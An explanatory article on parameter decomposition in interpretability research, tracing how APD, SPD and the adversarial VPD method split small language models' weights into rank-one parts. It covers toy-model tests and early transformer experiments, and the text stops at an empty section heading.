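# Decomposing the weights of small language models into labelled parts

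## Why take apart weights rather than activations

Parameter decomposition is a way of studying a trained neural network by writing its weights as a sum of many simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The result is a set of large tables of numbers, with nothing to indicate which numbers do what.

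Most work in the field has studied activations, the signals that pass through a model's weights, rather than the weights themselves. The case for studying the weights instead depends on some details of how language models are built.

### Inside a small language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a small model of the standard design, with 67 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that list and adds its result to it.

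The model has four attention layers and four MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads working in parallel, and each head calculates how much the current position should draw on each earlier one. The head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from the others, then brings in "values" from the positions that match well. Separate matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and a fourth writes the result back to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a simple nonlinear function damps most of the negative ones, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are the layer's neurons. Each pair of layers therefore has six matrices, and the model has 24 in all.

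The entries of these matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training, whatever text the model receives. Activations are the numbers the matrices produce as the model processes an input, including the residual stream, and they change with every input. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares studying activations to inspecting a program's variables while it runs, without ever opening the source code. The comparison is fair, except that weights, unlike source code, aren't written for people to read.

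### Directions, overlaps and removals

The building block of the later methods is the rank-one matrix. It has one direction to read from, *v*, and one to write to, *u*. Given an input *x*, it measures how far *x* points along *v* and outputs that many copies of *u*:

(*u v*ᵀ) *x* = *u* (*v* · *x*)

If *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) has a component of 3 along *v*, so the output is 3*u* = (0, 6). The 5 doesn't affect the output because it lies in a direction perpendicular to *v*. A rank-one matrix also takes little space to store. A full 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one matrix of the same shape needs only two lists of 768 numbers.

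A list of 768 numbers has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent more features than that, where a feature is a property that an input may or may not have. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pass five features through a bottleneck of two numbers. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept more than two and let their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

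When the directions of features overlap, a reading of one feature also picks up the others, which is called interference. If three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, a feature of strength 1 along its own direction also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. A nonlinear step that discards negative numbers removes this interference, as long as two features are seldom present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a case in which two features share a single number. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear one recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

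A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. The weights are harder to interpret too, because a matrix that serves more features than it has rows or columns may hold more separate mechanisms than its dimensions suggest.

Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means removing it wholly or partly and checking whether the output changes. If a part contributes 0.4 to a score of 2.0, full ablation leaves 1.6 and half ablation leaves 1.8. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hope behind this with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The machinery for that fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but deleting it should leave the output unchanged on a text that has nothing to do with the sky.

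Two measures are commonly used to judge whether an altered model gives "the same output" as the original. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of predictions. For original probabilities *p* and altered probabilities *q*, it is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, which is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives "his" and "her" a probability of 0.5 each, and an ablated copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.51. If the next word is "his", the ablated copy has the better cross-entropy loss, even though it no longer behaves like the original. Parameter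 decomposition aims to reproduce the model, including its mistakes, so for language models its training relies on KL divergence.

### What dictionaries of activations leave out

Researchers have usually dealt with superposition by looking for the overlapping directions in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary has far more entries than the vector has dimensions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a recipe in which far fewer entries than dimensions may be active on any one input. Researchers then collect the texts on which an entry is active and try to name it.

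A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an autoencoder as only reconstructing a state. A cross-layer transcoder works the same way, but its units write to several layers at once.

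Shi and colleagues conclude that the features these tools recover are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. The complaints about the tools come mostly from people who went on to build the alternative, which is a reason for some caution, though some of the complaints have support elsewhere.

One complaint about dictionaries is that they describe what a network represents but not how it computes it. A dictionary can show that a model has a feature for Paris without showing how the model builds that feature or uses it next. Braun and colleagues point to an earlier finding that an autoencoder's entry for Einstein lay close in direction to its entries for physics, Germany and famous people. An autoencoder treats these entries as separate units, so it doesn't explain why they are close. They suspect that the explanation lies in the weights, because the network applies its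 physics-related machinery to anything that points in that direction. The idea is attractive, but their experiments used toy networks that had no representation of Einstein. Separately, the usual ways of evaluating dictionaries may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

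This complaint applies less to transcoders, since they have to reproduce a computation. *Sparse Transformer* reports the conjecture that this makes them more faithful to the network's mechanisms than autoencoders are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines 13 transcoders on models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and finds that many of their features are essentially the model's own neurons, but it leaves open whether transcoders in general learn faithful decompositions.

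A transcoder imitates a layer, but it is much wider and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the layer could not. It can match the layer's outputs on every input tested and still compute them differently, so the explanation may fail on unfamiliar data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also describes this weakness, along with a proposed remedy that penalises differences between the derivatives of the two systems. Bushnaq and colleagues add that when an explanation describes a substitute, it is hard to know which weights of the real model to edit. Decomposing the weights themselves avoids the problem, because any combination of the parts is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

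Another problem is feature splitting, in which broad dictionary entries tend to break up into many narrow ones as researchers enlarge the dictionary. For example, if a layer only applies one linear map, the same for every input, a transcoder with a small dictionary will cover it with a few general entries. A larger dictionary can cover the same layer with thousands of specialised entries, each active on a small part of the data, and will get a better score for doing so, although the layer is no more complicated. The added entries catalogue the data in finer detail, and nothing in the training objective marks the point at which the splitting should stop.

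Goodfire's *Paper Summary* counts attention among the field's most persistent bottlenecks. Attention layers combine information from many positions through a function (the softmax) that makes a head's weightings compete with one another. Braun and colleagues argue that no finite dictionary of directions is likely to approximate such a function well. A single attention behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case the head is the wrong unit of study. But the query, key, value and output matrices are ordinary matrices, so a method that splits matrices needs no special version for them.

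### Three parts in a plane

Splitting a matrix is easy. Finding the split that reflects how the network works is another matter, and a small example shows why. Take three read directions of length one, 120 degrees apart in a plane: *v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−½, √3/2) and *v*₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Let each have a rank-one part that reads from it and writes back to it. The sum of the three is

*v*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *v*₃*v*₃ᵀ = 1.5 *I*

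where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every input as it is. The diagonal entries come to 1 + ¼ + ¼ and 0 + ¾ + ¾, and the off-diagonal entries cancel. The total simply makes every input half as long again, whatever its direction, so all trace of the three directions has gone. Turn all three by ten degrees and the sum is the same matrix. Five evenly spaced directions, each weighted by 0.6, also give the same matrix.

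The standard tool for splitting a matrix is singular value decomposition. It returns rank-one parts whose read directions are all perpendicular to one another, and whose write directions are too. A plane can hold at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so here it returns at most two parts. Because this matrix stretches everything equally, any perpendicular pair is valid, and the pair a computer returns is arbitrary. Braun and colleagues likewise object that singular value decomposition cannot find the five mechanisms in the network with five features in two dimensions, because it cannot return more parts than the rank of the matrix, which is two.

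We can distinguish the three-part decomposition from its rivals by looking at the rest of the network. Suppose that the next layer has three detectors, one for each direction, and that each fires when its reading exceeds 0.75. When the input is *v*₁, the full matrix gives readings of 1.5, −0.75 and −0.75, so only the first detector fires. Without the second and third parts, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same detector fires. Without the first part, the readings are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, and no detector fires. The network therefore needs only the first part on this input, and by symmetry it needs only the corresponding part for each of the other two directions.

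If the next layer uses the exact length of the output, removing the second and third parts affects that layer, because it shortens the output from 1.5 to 1. The argument for three parts then fails, even though the matrix and its inputs are unchanged. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) found in a closely related case that the number of features passing through a matrix does not determine its number of parts. They inserted an identity matrix into the two-dimensional middle of the five-feature network. As they had predicted, their method split that matrix into two parts rather than five, because the network needs the whole matrix on almost every input.

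### Four requirements

In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues turn these considerations into four requirements. The parts must sum to the original weights. The network must need few of them on any one input. Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. Each part must also be simple.

Requiring the parts to sum to the original weights ties the decomposition to those weights, which a transcoder does not do, but it does not ensure that the parts reflect how the model works. Braun and colleagues, who had three requirements but not yet the one about combinations, argued that the sum would rule out feature splitting, since adding more parts would spoil the total. A counterexample from the 2026 paper shows that this is not enough. For every text in the training data, one could create a part that reproduces the model's output on that text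 and label it the only part needed there. One could then add a last part, equal to the original weights minus all the other parts, and label it unneeded everywhere. The total would be exact and each text would need only one part, but the decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

The lookup table is ruled out by the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. If the parts invented for other texts were unneeded on this one, leaving some of them switched on would be safe, and in the lookup table it is not. The rule also counts two parts whose effects cancel as needed, because deleting both does no harm but deleting only one does. Nobody can check every combination, since twenty unneeded parts can be kept or dropped in more than a million ways, even without counting partial removal. The methods differ in how they pick the combinations to try.

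Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as a single part. Restricting parts to rank one helps but is not enough, as the example in the plane shows. There, 1.5 *I* can be split into a horizontal part and a vertical part. With the three detectors in place, the horizontal part alone is enough for *v*₁, and the vertical part alone is enough for *v*₂ and *v*₃. This split has the right sum, needs only one part per input, still works when the other part is removed, and uses two parts where the intended answer uses three. However, the vertical part combines two functions, one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions and added a penalty on parts that the network needs too often. They do not claim that this penalty is the best measure of simplicity, and say that a principled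 one is still missing.

They consider parts that meet all four requirements strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. They concede in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Several of the same researchers then moved to Goodfire. Goodfire published the stochastic version in June 2025, though most of that work was done at Apollo, and the adversarial version in 2026.

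## The first methods and the toy models they were tested on

The requirements describe a finished decomposition but not how to find one. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first of the three methods, starts with random parts and adjusts them by gradient descent, the procedure that trains ordinary networks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), has the same goal but changes most of the steps. The researchers tried both methods on toy models, which are networks small enough that the researchers could work out the right parts in advance. The adversarial version (VPD) has since gone well beyond these results, but much of its design responds to problems that came up in this earlier work.

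### Full-size parts and the top-k rule

Braun and colleagues write all of a network's weights as one list, the parameter vector. Each part in APD is a list of the same length, so a part can include weights from any neuron in any layer. Training then applies the same two steps to each batch of inputs.

APD first estimates how much each part matters on each input, using gradient attributions rather than removing parts. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes. APD multiplies these rates by a part's entries and adds up the products to get a rough estimate of the part's contribution.

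The second step keeps the *k* parts with the highest attributions, adds them together, and runs the network with that sum in place of the real weights. APD applies the limit to a whole batch. With 100 inputs and an average of two parts per input, it keeps the 200 highest attributions, so one input may get five parts and another none.

Three losses guide the training:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of all the parts and the original weights.
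- The minimality loss compares the output of the top-*k* network with the original output. In some runs it also compares internal activations, because the parts could otherwise reach the same output by a different computation.
- The simplicity loss pushes the matrices inside each active part towards low rank.

Rank changes only in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The simplicity loss instead raises each singular value to a power *p* between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With *p* = ½, one singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two of 0.5 give about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower when a part is concentrated in fewer directions.

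### What APD recovered

The first test used the network that passes five features through two numbers and a larger version that passes 40 features through ten. The weight matrix has one column per feature. If only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column, so the correct decomposition has one part per column.

Braun and colleagues compared each column with the part closest to it in direction. They took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, and divided the part's length by the column's length. The average cosines were above 0.99 in both networks, but the parts were 11 percent too short in the small network and 6 percent too short in the larger one. The researchers suspect that the simplicity loss, which favours small singular values, conflicted with the minimality loss. The five-feature case was also brittle and needed an adjustment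 to the attributions that didn't help elsewhere.

In the second test, a network had to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and had to return *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each input, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. An input of 0.5 should give 1, and an input of −0.5 should give −0.5. If each neuron computed one function, the network would handle only half the inputs. The trained network did better by sharing the computation among groups of neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation rather than superposition because they weren't sure that it depended on rare inputs, as superposition does.

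They trained 130 parts, since some always fall out of use. APD found a part for each of the 100 functions, and each part used largely the same neurons as the network did. They then switched off half of the parts at random. The error rose only a little when the parts for the current inputs stayed on, but it rose a lot when those parts were among the ones removed. However, some parts also partly computed a second function, so removing them caused errors on inputs that should have been unaffected.

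In a third network, the same 50 neurons were split into two layers of 25. APD again found parts for the individual functions, now with weights in both layers, which supports the claim that a part need not be confined to one layer. More of the parts combined two functions than in the single-layer network.

### Why it stalled

The most obvious problem was memory. The two matrices in the compressed-computation network have 100,000 entries together, so 130 parts, each the size of the full network, take 13 million numbers to store. Larger networks need larger parts and presumably more of them. Braun and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of weights.

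The second problem was that APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, and *k* caused the most trouble. In a toy model the experimenter knows roughly how many features are present at a time, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model. Even when *k* is right on average, some batches contain fewer features than it allows for. In those batches the top-*k* rule still switches on the full number of parts, so a single function ends up spread over several of them. If *k* is too small, training favours parts that cover two functions at once.

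APD's attributions were also doubtful because they used gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change, to predict the effect of removing a part entirely. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change hardly matters and the gradient is close to zero. But removing the part that makes the head attend there could change the output completely.

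### Splitting gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a different method, L3D, which decomposes gradients. For each input, L3D takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference and calculates how the gap between the two outputs would respond to a small change in each weight. This gives one gradient per input, with one number for each weight. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each gradient.

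In the five-feature network, the method found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent. A harder network computed weighted sums of ten inputs, so its mechanisms shared weights. The error there was 6.4 percent, and the coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read off the directions agreed well with the true ones (*r*² = 0.92). They also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. One had its strongest effects after the word "Thank", where it shifted the score of "you". However, the error for that block was 40 percent, and the evidence that the directions are meaningful comes from reading their top examples.

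L3D's directions indicate which weight changes the network is sensitive to on a given input. They need not add up to the network's weights, so they aren't a list of its parts. In the toy models, moving the weights along a direction mostly affected the relevant inputs, even when the moves were fairly large. Chrisman and colleagues still consider the method's reliance on local gradients a challenge that may be hard to overcome.

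### Random removal in place of attributions

SPD (Bushnaq et al., 2025) splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents instead of using APD's full-size parts, and it drops gradient attributions. In the compressed-computation network, each subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers, so 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices take 210,000, compared with 13 million for APD. Each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards if a mechanism has rank above one or spans several layers.

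SPD replaces the top-*k* rule with a prediction. Each subcomponent has its own very small network, which takes one number, the input's reading along the subcomponent's read direction *v*, and returns a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 is a claim that one can remove the subcomponent on this input without changing the output. SPD tests the claim by removing a random amount. It draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

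*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *r*

If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If *g* is 0.95, the mask lies between 0.95 and 1, so at most 5% of the subcomponent is removed. If *g* is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. Each subcomponent gets its own random mask, and the network then runs with all the masks applied.

Training now uses two opposing losses. One compares the masked network's output with the original output, and it rises when the removals change that output. The other penalises every importance above zero. Without this penalty, the small networks could keep the first loss low by marking everything as essential. The penalty should lead them to assign a high importance only where removal would change the output. SPD keeps the faithfulness loss and adds a version of the output comparison that masks one layer at a time, because masking everything at once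 gives a noisy signal.

The team had previously used an early form of the random-removal test only to check finished decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on it. One benefit is that even a subcomponent with zero importance is nearly always partly on, so training can still correct it, whereas APD could not correct parts outside the top *k* in this way. SPD also has no separate simplicity loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues say this is why the shrinkage disappeared.

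The match to the known answers did improve. A value of 1 is perfect for both measures:

| Toy network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, added identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, added identity matrix | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

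In the five-feature network, SPD had room for 20 subcomponents but used only five, leaving the others with almost no weight. In the largest of the four networks, it split the added identity matrix into ten subcomponents rather than 40. Both results support the claim that spare capacity doesn't lead to feature splitting, at least for a single linear map.

### A disagreement about the right answer

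In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the matrix that feeds the 50 neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) also reports 100 mechanisms for that matrix, although Sharkey helped develop both earlier methods.

The two methods disagreed about the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD split it into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD returned 50 subcomponents that the network appeared to need all together for every input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they originally considered both answers possible, but now think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of *k*. There is some support for this, since SPD's subcomponents don't take on second functions and match the network's weights more closely.

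The result also depends on how heavily SPD penalises importance. If the penalty is too light, SPD marks several subcomponents as important for the same input. If it is too heavy, the output matrix splits into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as it did under APD, while the importances fall below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse. These problems are a reason to prefer a middle setting, but the researchers didn't know the correct decomposition of this matrix in advance and used SPD, the newer of the two methods they were testing, to decide what it was.

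SPD also decomposed deeper networks than APD could. In a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 neurons, 17 in each layer, it found one mechanism per function on the input side and a single rank-51 component on the output side, both spread over all three layers. Results for the multilayer networks varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

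### First attempts on transformers

None of these networks processes text or has an attention layer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Both were independent researchers, though they had contributed to SPD's open-source code and discussed the work with SPD's developers.

Christensen and Smith first changed the way SPD predicts importance. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for predicting what follows "manager". A predictor that looks at each word separately may have to give both the same importance. They put a small attention layer in front of the predictors, so that each one receives information about the other positions and its own place in the sequence. This slows training; on sequences of 1,024 tokens,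 their efficient version ran six steps a second, compared with nine for the original.

The toy model had to learn induction, or continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A special marker appears at a random place in a sequence of 64 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed the first marker. The model has two attention layers with one head each. The first layer adds information to the token after the first marker, showing that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token with this information and copies its identity.

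SPD recovered this two-step circuit. It could use up to 100 subcomponents in each matrix, but in five of the six matrices it used just one, which was mostly active at the expected positions. In the sixth matrix, which carries the copied token's identity, it used 11. Christensen and Smith think one direction isn't enough there because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's outputs were very close to the original's. Its attention patterns were close in the second layer (a KL divergence of 0.002) but less so in the first (0.385). The larger divergence may come from positions that don't affect the answer.

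The other experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Christensen and Smith decomposed it on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and didn't try to explain the whole model. For this run they used a simpler importance predictor without the attention layer.

Training on only two sentences leaves most of the model idle, so the decomposition could write a new, shorter computation into the idle weights, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that output "golf" directly. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random selection of layers at a time and left the others unchanged. A shortcut is then missing whenever its layer isn't replaced, and it may clash with the original weights in other layers.

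They found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, in the first MLP layer, looked specific to the athletes. Two responded to "obe" and "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on a set of 100 other facts. For Bryant, the effect was strongest when they suppressed a direction for both names. The model still output "Tiger Woods" when they prompted it for the most famous athlete in golf.

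Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts. The first layer may instead only recognise the names, with later layers supplying the sport. In that case, suppressing a name would remove the sport along with much else about the person. Prompts about other facts of Bryant's life would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What these experiments left unchecked

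In their 2026 paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues object that no application of SPD had measured whether the output survives removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. They describe the GPT-2 work as covering a single layer, although Christensen and Smith's training losses cover several. The objection applies regardless of the number of layers. Suppose the output fails only when 20 particular masks are above one half and 20 others are below. Random draws produce that combination about once in a trillion attempts, so a decomposition can pass every random test and still contain subcomponents wrongly marked as unimportant.

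Vigouroux and Sharkey raise a separate problem with using isolated prompts. On two sentences, a layer's activations cover only a small part of the space that they cover on ordinary text. If every activation on those sentences has a third coordinate of zero, the read directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 7) give identical readings, and training doesn't favour either one. On other text, their readings can be quite different. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a model of about GPT-2 small's size, using two short lines of Python code. Decomposing on those lines alone reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of the subcomponents had heavy side effects on general text. This is in tension with the isolated effects that Christensen and Smith found on their 100 facts. The two experiments used different models, losses and tests, so Vigouroux and Sharkey's result doesn't refute Christensen and Smith's,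 but it makes a list of 100 facts look like a fairly weak test.

### What a known answer can establish

Toy models are most useful for catching failures. If a method can't find five mechanisms in a network built around five features, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Toy models also allow exact comparisons between methods. We can tell from the table above that SPD beats APD on length because we know the correct lengths, which we don't for any language model.

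Success on a toy model is weaker evidence. The experimenters choose inputs in which only a few features are present at a time, so the sparse structure that the method is meant to find is there from the start. A toy model therefore can't show whether language models have the same structure. The experimenters also know the correct answer for a toy model, which they don't for a real one. They can adjust the settings until the method produces that answer, and they used it to group SPD's subcomponents into components.

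Some difficulties may not show up in toy models. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that networks sometimes do the same job in several redundant ways. A decomposition might reproduce the output with one of them and miss the others, and a toy model with only one mechanism per function would never reveal this. They add that nobody has yet dealt with the problem for whole-model decompositions either.

The 2026 paper also shows a flaw in SPD using a toy model that needs no training. In this model, 64 rank-one circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is in use at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at the same neurons, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight subcomponents therefore needs only one per input, as does the correct decomposition into 64, so SPD's penalty on importance doesn't favor the correct one. VPD adds a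 penalty on frequently needed subcomponents, which is meant to prevent this, and also supplements the random masks with adversarial ones.

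## How adversarial parameter decomposition works

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, predicted importances and random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial masks and the frequency penalty, and replaced the predictor with a much larger one. Training adjusts only the subcomponents and the predictor, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

### Subcomponents and a remainder

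VPD writes each of the model's 24 matrices as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*_C *v*_Cᵀ + Δ

Here *C* is the number of subcomponents available for that matrix, and Δ, the delta component, is the difference between *W* and the sum of the subcomponents. The subcomponents and Δ therefore sum to exactly *W* from the first step of training. SPD had no delta component and relied on a loss to bring the sum of its subcomponents close to *W*.

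The researchers choose *C* in advance, and it can be larger than the matrix's number of rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. The two MLP matrices in each layer got 3,072 and 3,584 subcomponents, although neither can have a rank above 768. In each attention layer, the value and output matrices got 1,024 each, and the query and key matrices 512 each. The whole model has 38,912 subcomponents.

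Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder Δ can have any rank, so a large piece of the computation could sit in it without being taken apart. VPD guards against this by fixing the importance of Δ at zero on every token. The tests then remove Δ like any other unimportant part, and the model has to work without it. Because the tests aren't perfect, VPD also penalises the size of Δ directly.

### Predicting what each token needs

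SPD predicted each importance from a single number. Bushnaq and colleagues had already suspected that larger models would need a more expressive predictor. VPD uses one transformer to predict the importances of all the subcomponents. At each token, the transformer takes the inputs to all 24 matrices, rescales them and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. After eight layers, it returns 38,912 importances. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model under study.

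The predictor also reads the text in both directions, whereas the language model uses only earlier tokens. Later tokens help because a key or value at one position matters only if a later position uses it. For example, whether the model needs to pass on the gender of a name depends on whether it has to predict a pronoun later.

The predictor's last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a plain cut-off, once a subcomponent's importance reached 0, small changes to the predictor would no longer affect it, so gradient descent could never bring the subcomponent back. VPD therefore passes on one hundredth of the gradient when the value is below 0, but only if this would raise the importance.

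SPD dealt with the same problem by letting masks fall slightly below zero, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found that negative masks made training unstable. In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the output matrix into many subcomponents if the penalty on importance was too heavy. That splitting largely disappears with the new rule, which gives some extra support to their view that the matrix is a single component of rank 50.

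### From importances to masks

The mask formula is the same as in SPD:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *r*

If *g* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the test removes 40 percent of the subcomponent. With *r* = 0 the mask would be 0.2, and with *r* = 1 it would be 1, leaving the subcomponent whole. The value 0.2 is used here for illustration, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that the predictor sorts subcomponents in a largely binary way, as important or unimportant.

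VPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and Δ by a separate mask, then adds the results to get a new matrix. The masks depend on the importances, which differ from token to token, so the altered model uses slightly different weights at each position in the text. Its predictions should still match the original model's, with a KL divergence close to zero. Ideally, they would match for every possible choice of *r*, for all subcomponents at once.

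### Why removal must work in any combination

This is a strict requirement. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +1 and −1 to a score of 5. Removing both leaves the score at 5, but removing only one changes it to 4 or 6, so VPD has to count both as important.

The rule may even be too strict in such cases. If the two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, researchers can group them into a single component and remove it without changing anything. But VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so during training both subcomponents count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know whether it matters much in practice.

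They accept the strictness mainly because it excludes the lookup table described earlier, which reproduces every output with a separate invented part and explains none of them. Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and there are three training inputs. The lookup table has three parts, each with the value 2 and each labelled as needed for only one input. It also has a leftover part of −4, labelled as never needed. The parts add up to 2, and each input gets the right output from its own part alone. But if we leave a second part switched on, the network multiplies by 4. The parts labelled as unneeded for an input can therefore change its output, so the decomposition fails the test.

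The rule also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains how the model closes a bracket in one text, and another set explains how it chooses a pronoun in a second text. If the rule holds, a model containing both sets gives approximately the right output on both texts, because anything the pronoun set adds is unimportant for the bracket, and vice versa. If the rule fails, each explanation may hold only while the other set's subcomponents are switched off, and researchers couldn't combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model.

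However, the rule misses the redundant mechanisms mentioned earlier. Once VPD marks one of them as important, the tests always leave it in place, so removing its duplicate never changes the output.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for this problem by building a toy model that had to copy a number using two attention layers. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other so that each would learn the whole task. They then applied their variant of VPD, which decomposes only the parts of the model needed for chosen inputs, and it missed many of the attention subcomponents. Because of such a gap, someone trying to delete a fact from a model could leave a second copy of it in place.

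### Random and adversarial removals

Nobody can test every choice of *r*, so VPD tests two kinds of sample.

For random removals, VPD draws each *r* uniformly between 0 and 1, as SPD did. SPD ran one test with all matrices masked and others with one matrix masked at a time, which would require 24 separate runs in this model. VPD instead masks a random number of matrices at each token, so a single run covers the range from one masked matrix to all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step works about as well as several.

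For adversarial removals, VPD searches for the values of *r* that change the output most. It uses projected gradient ascent, which takes three operations:

1. Calculate how the KL divergence would respond to a small change in each *r*.
2. Move each *r* in the direction that increases the divergence.
3. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. A step from 0.9 to 1.1, for instance, ends at 1.

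Repeating these operations makes the removals more damaging. The search can substantially change a subcomponent's mask only when its importance is low, because a subcomponent with *g* = 1 keeps a mask of 1 whatever the value of *r*. Goodfire describes the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the predictor's selection. After a damaging removal, training can change the subcomponents or mark them as more important.

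The main evidence that this search is needed comes from training without it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that random removals were enough in many toy models but caused several problems in language models. In decompositions trained only on random removals, they could find values of *r* that made the model's output worse than random, even though everything they removed was supposed to be unimportant. They also trained a control version of their main decomposition, identical except that it lacked the adversarial loss. The version with the loss did much better, especially when *r* was small.

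Small values of *r* remove almost everything unimportant, but random draws hardly ever make all the values small at once. With 3,072 independent draws for one matrix, the average *r* almost always lies between 0.48 and 0.52, so in every test the unimportant subcomponents stay about half on, on average. This probably explains much of the difference between the two versions. It also suggests that the failure is serious, because people who read a decomposition usually want to know what the important subcomponents do by themselves.

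### How hard the search should be

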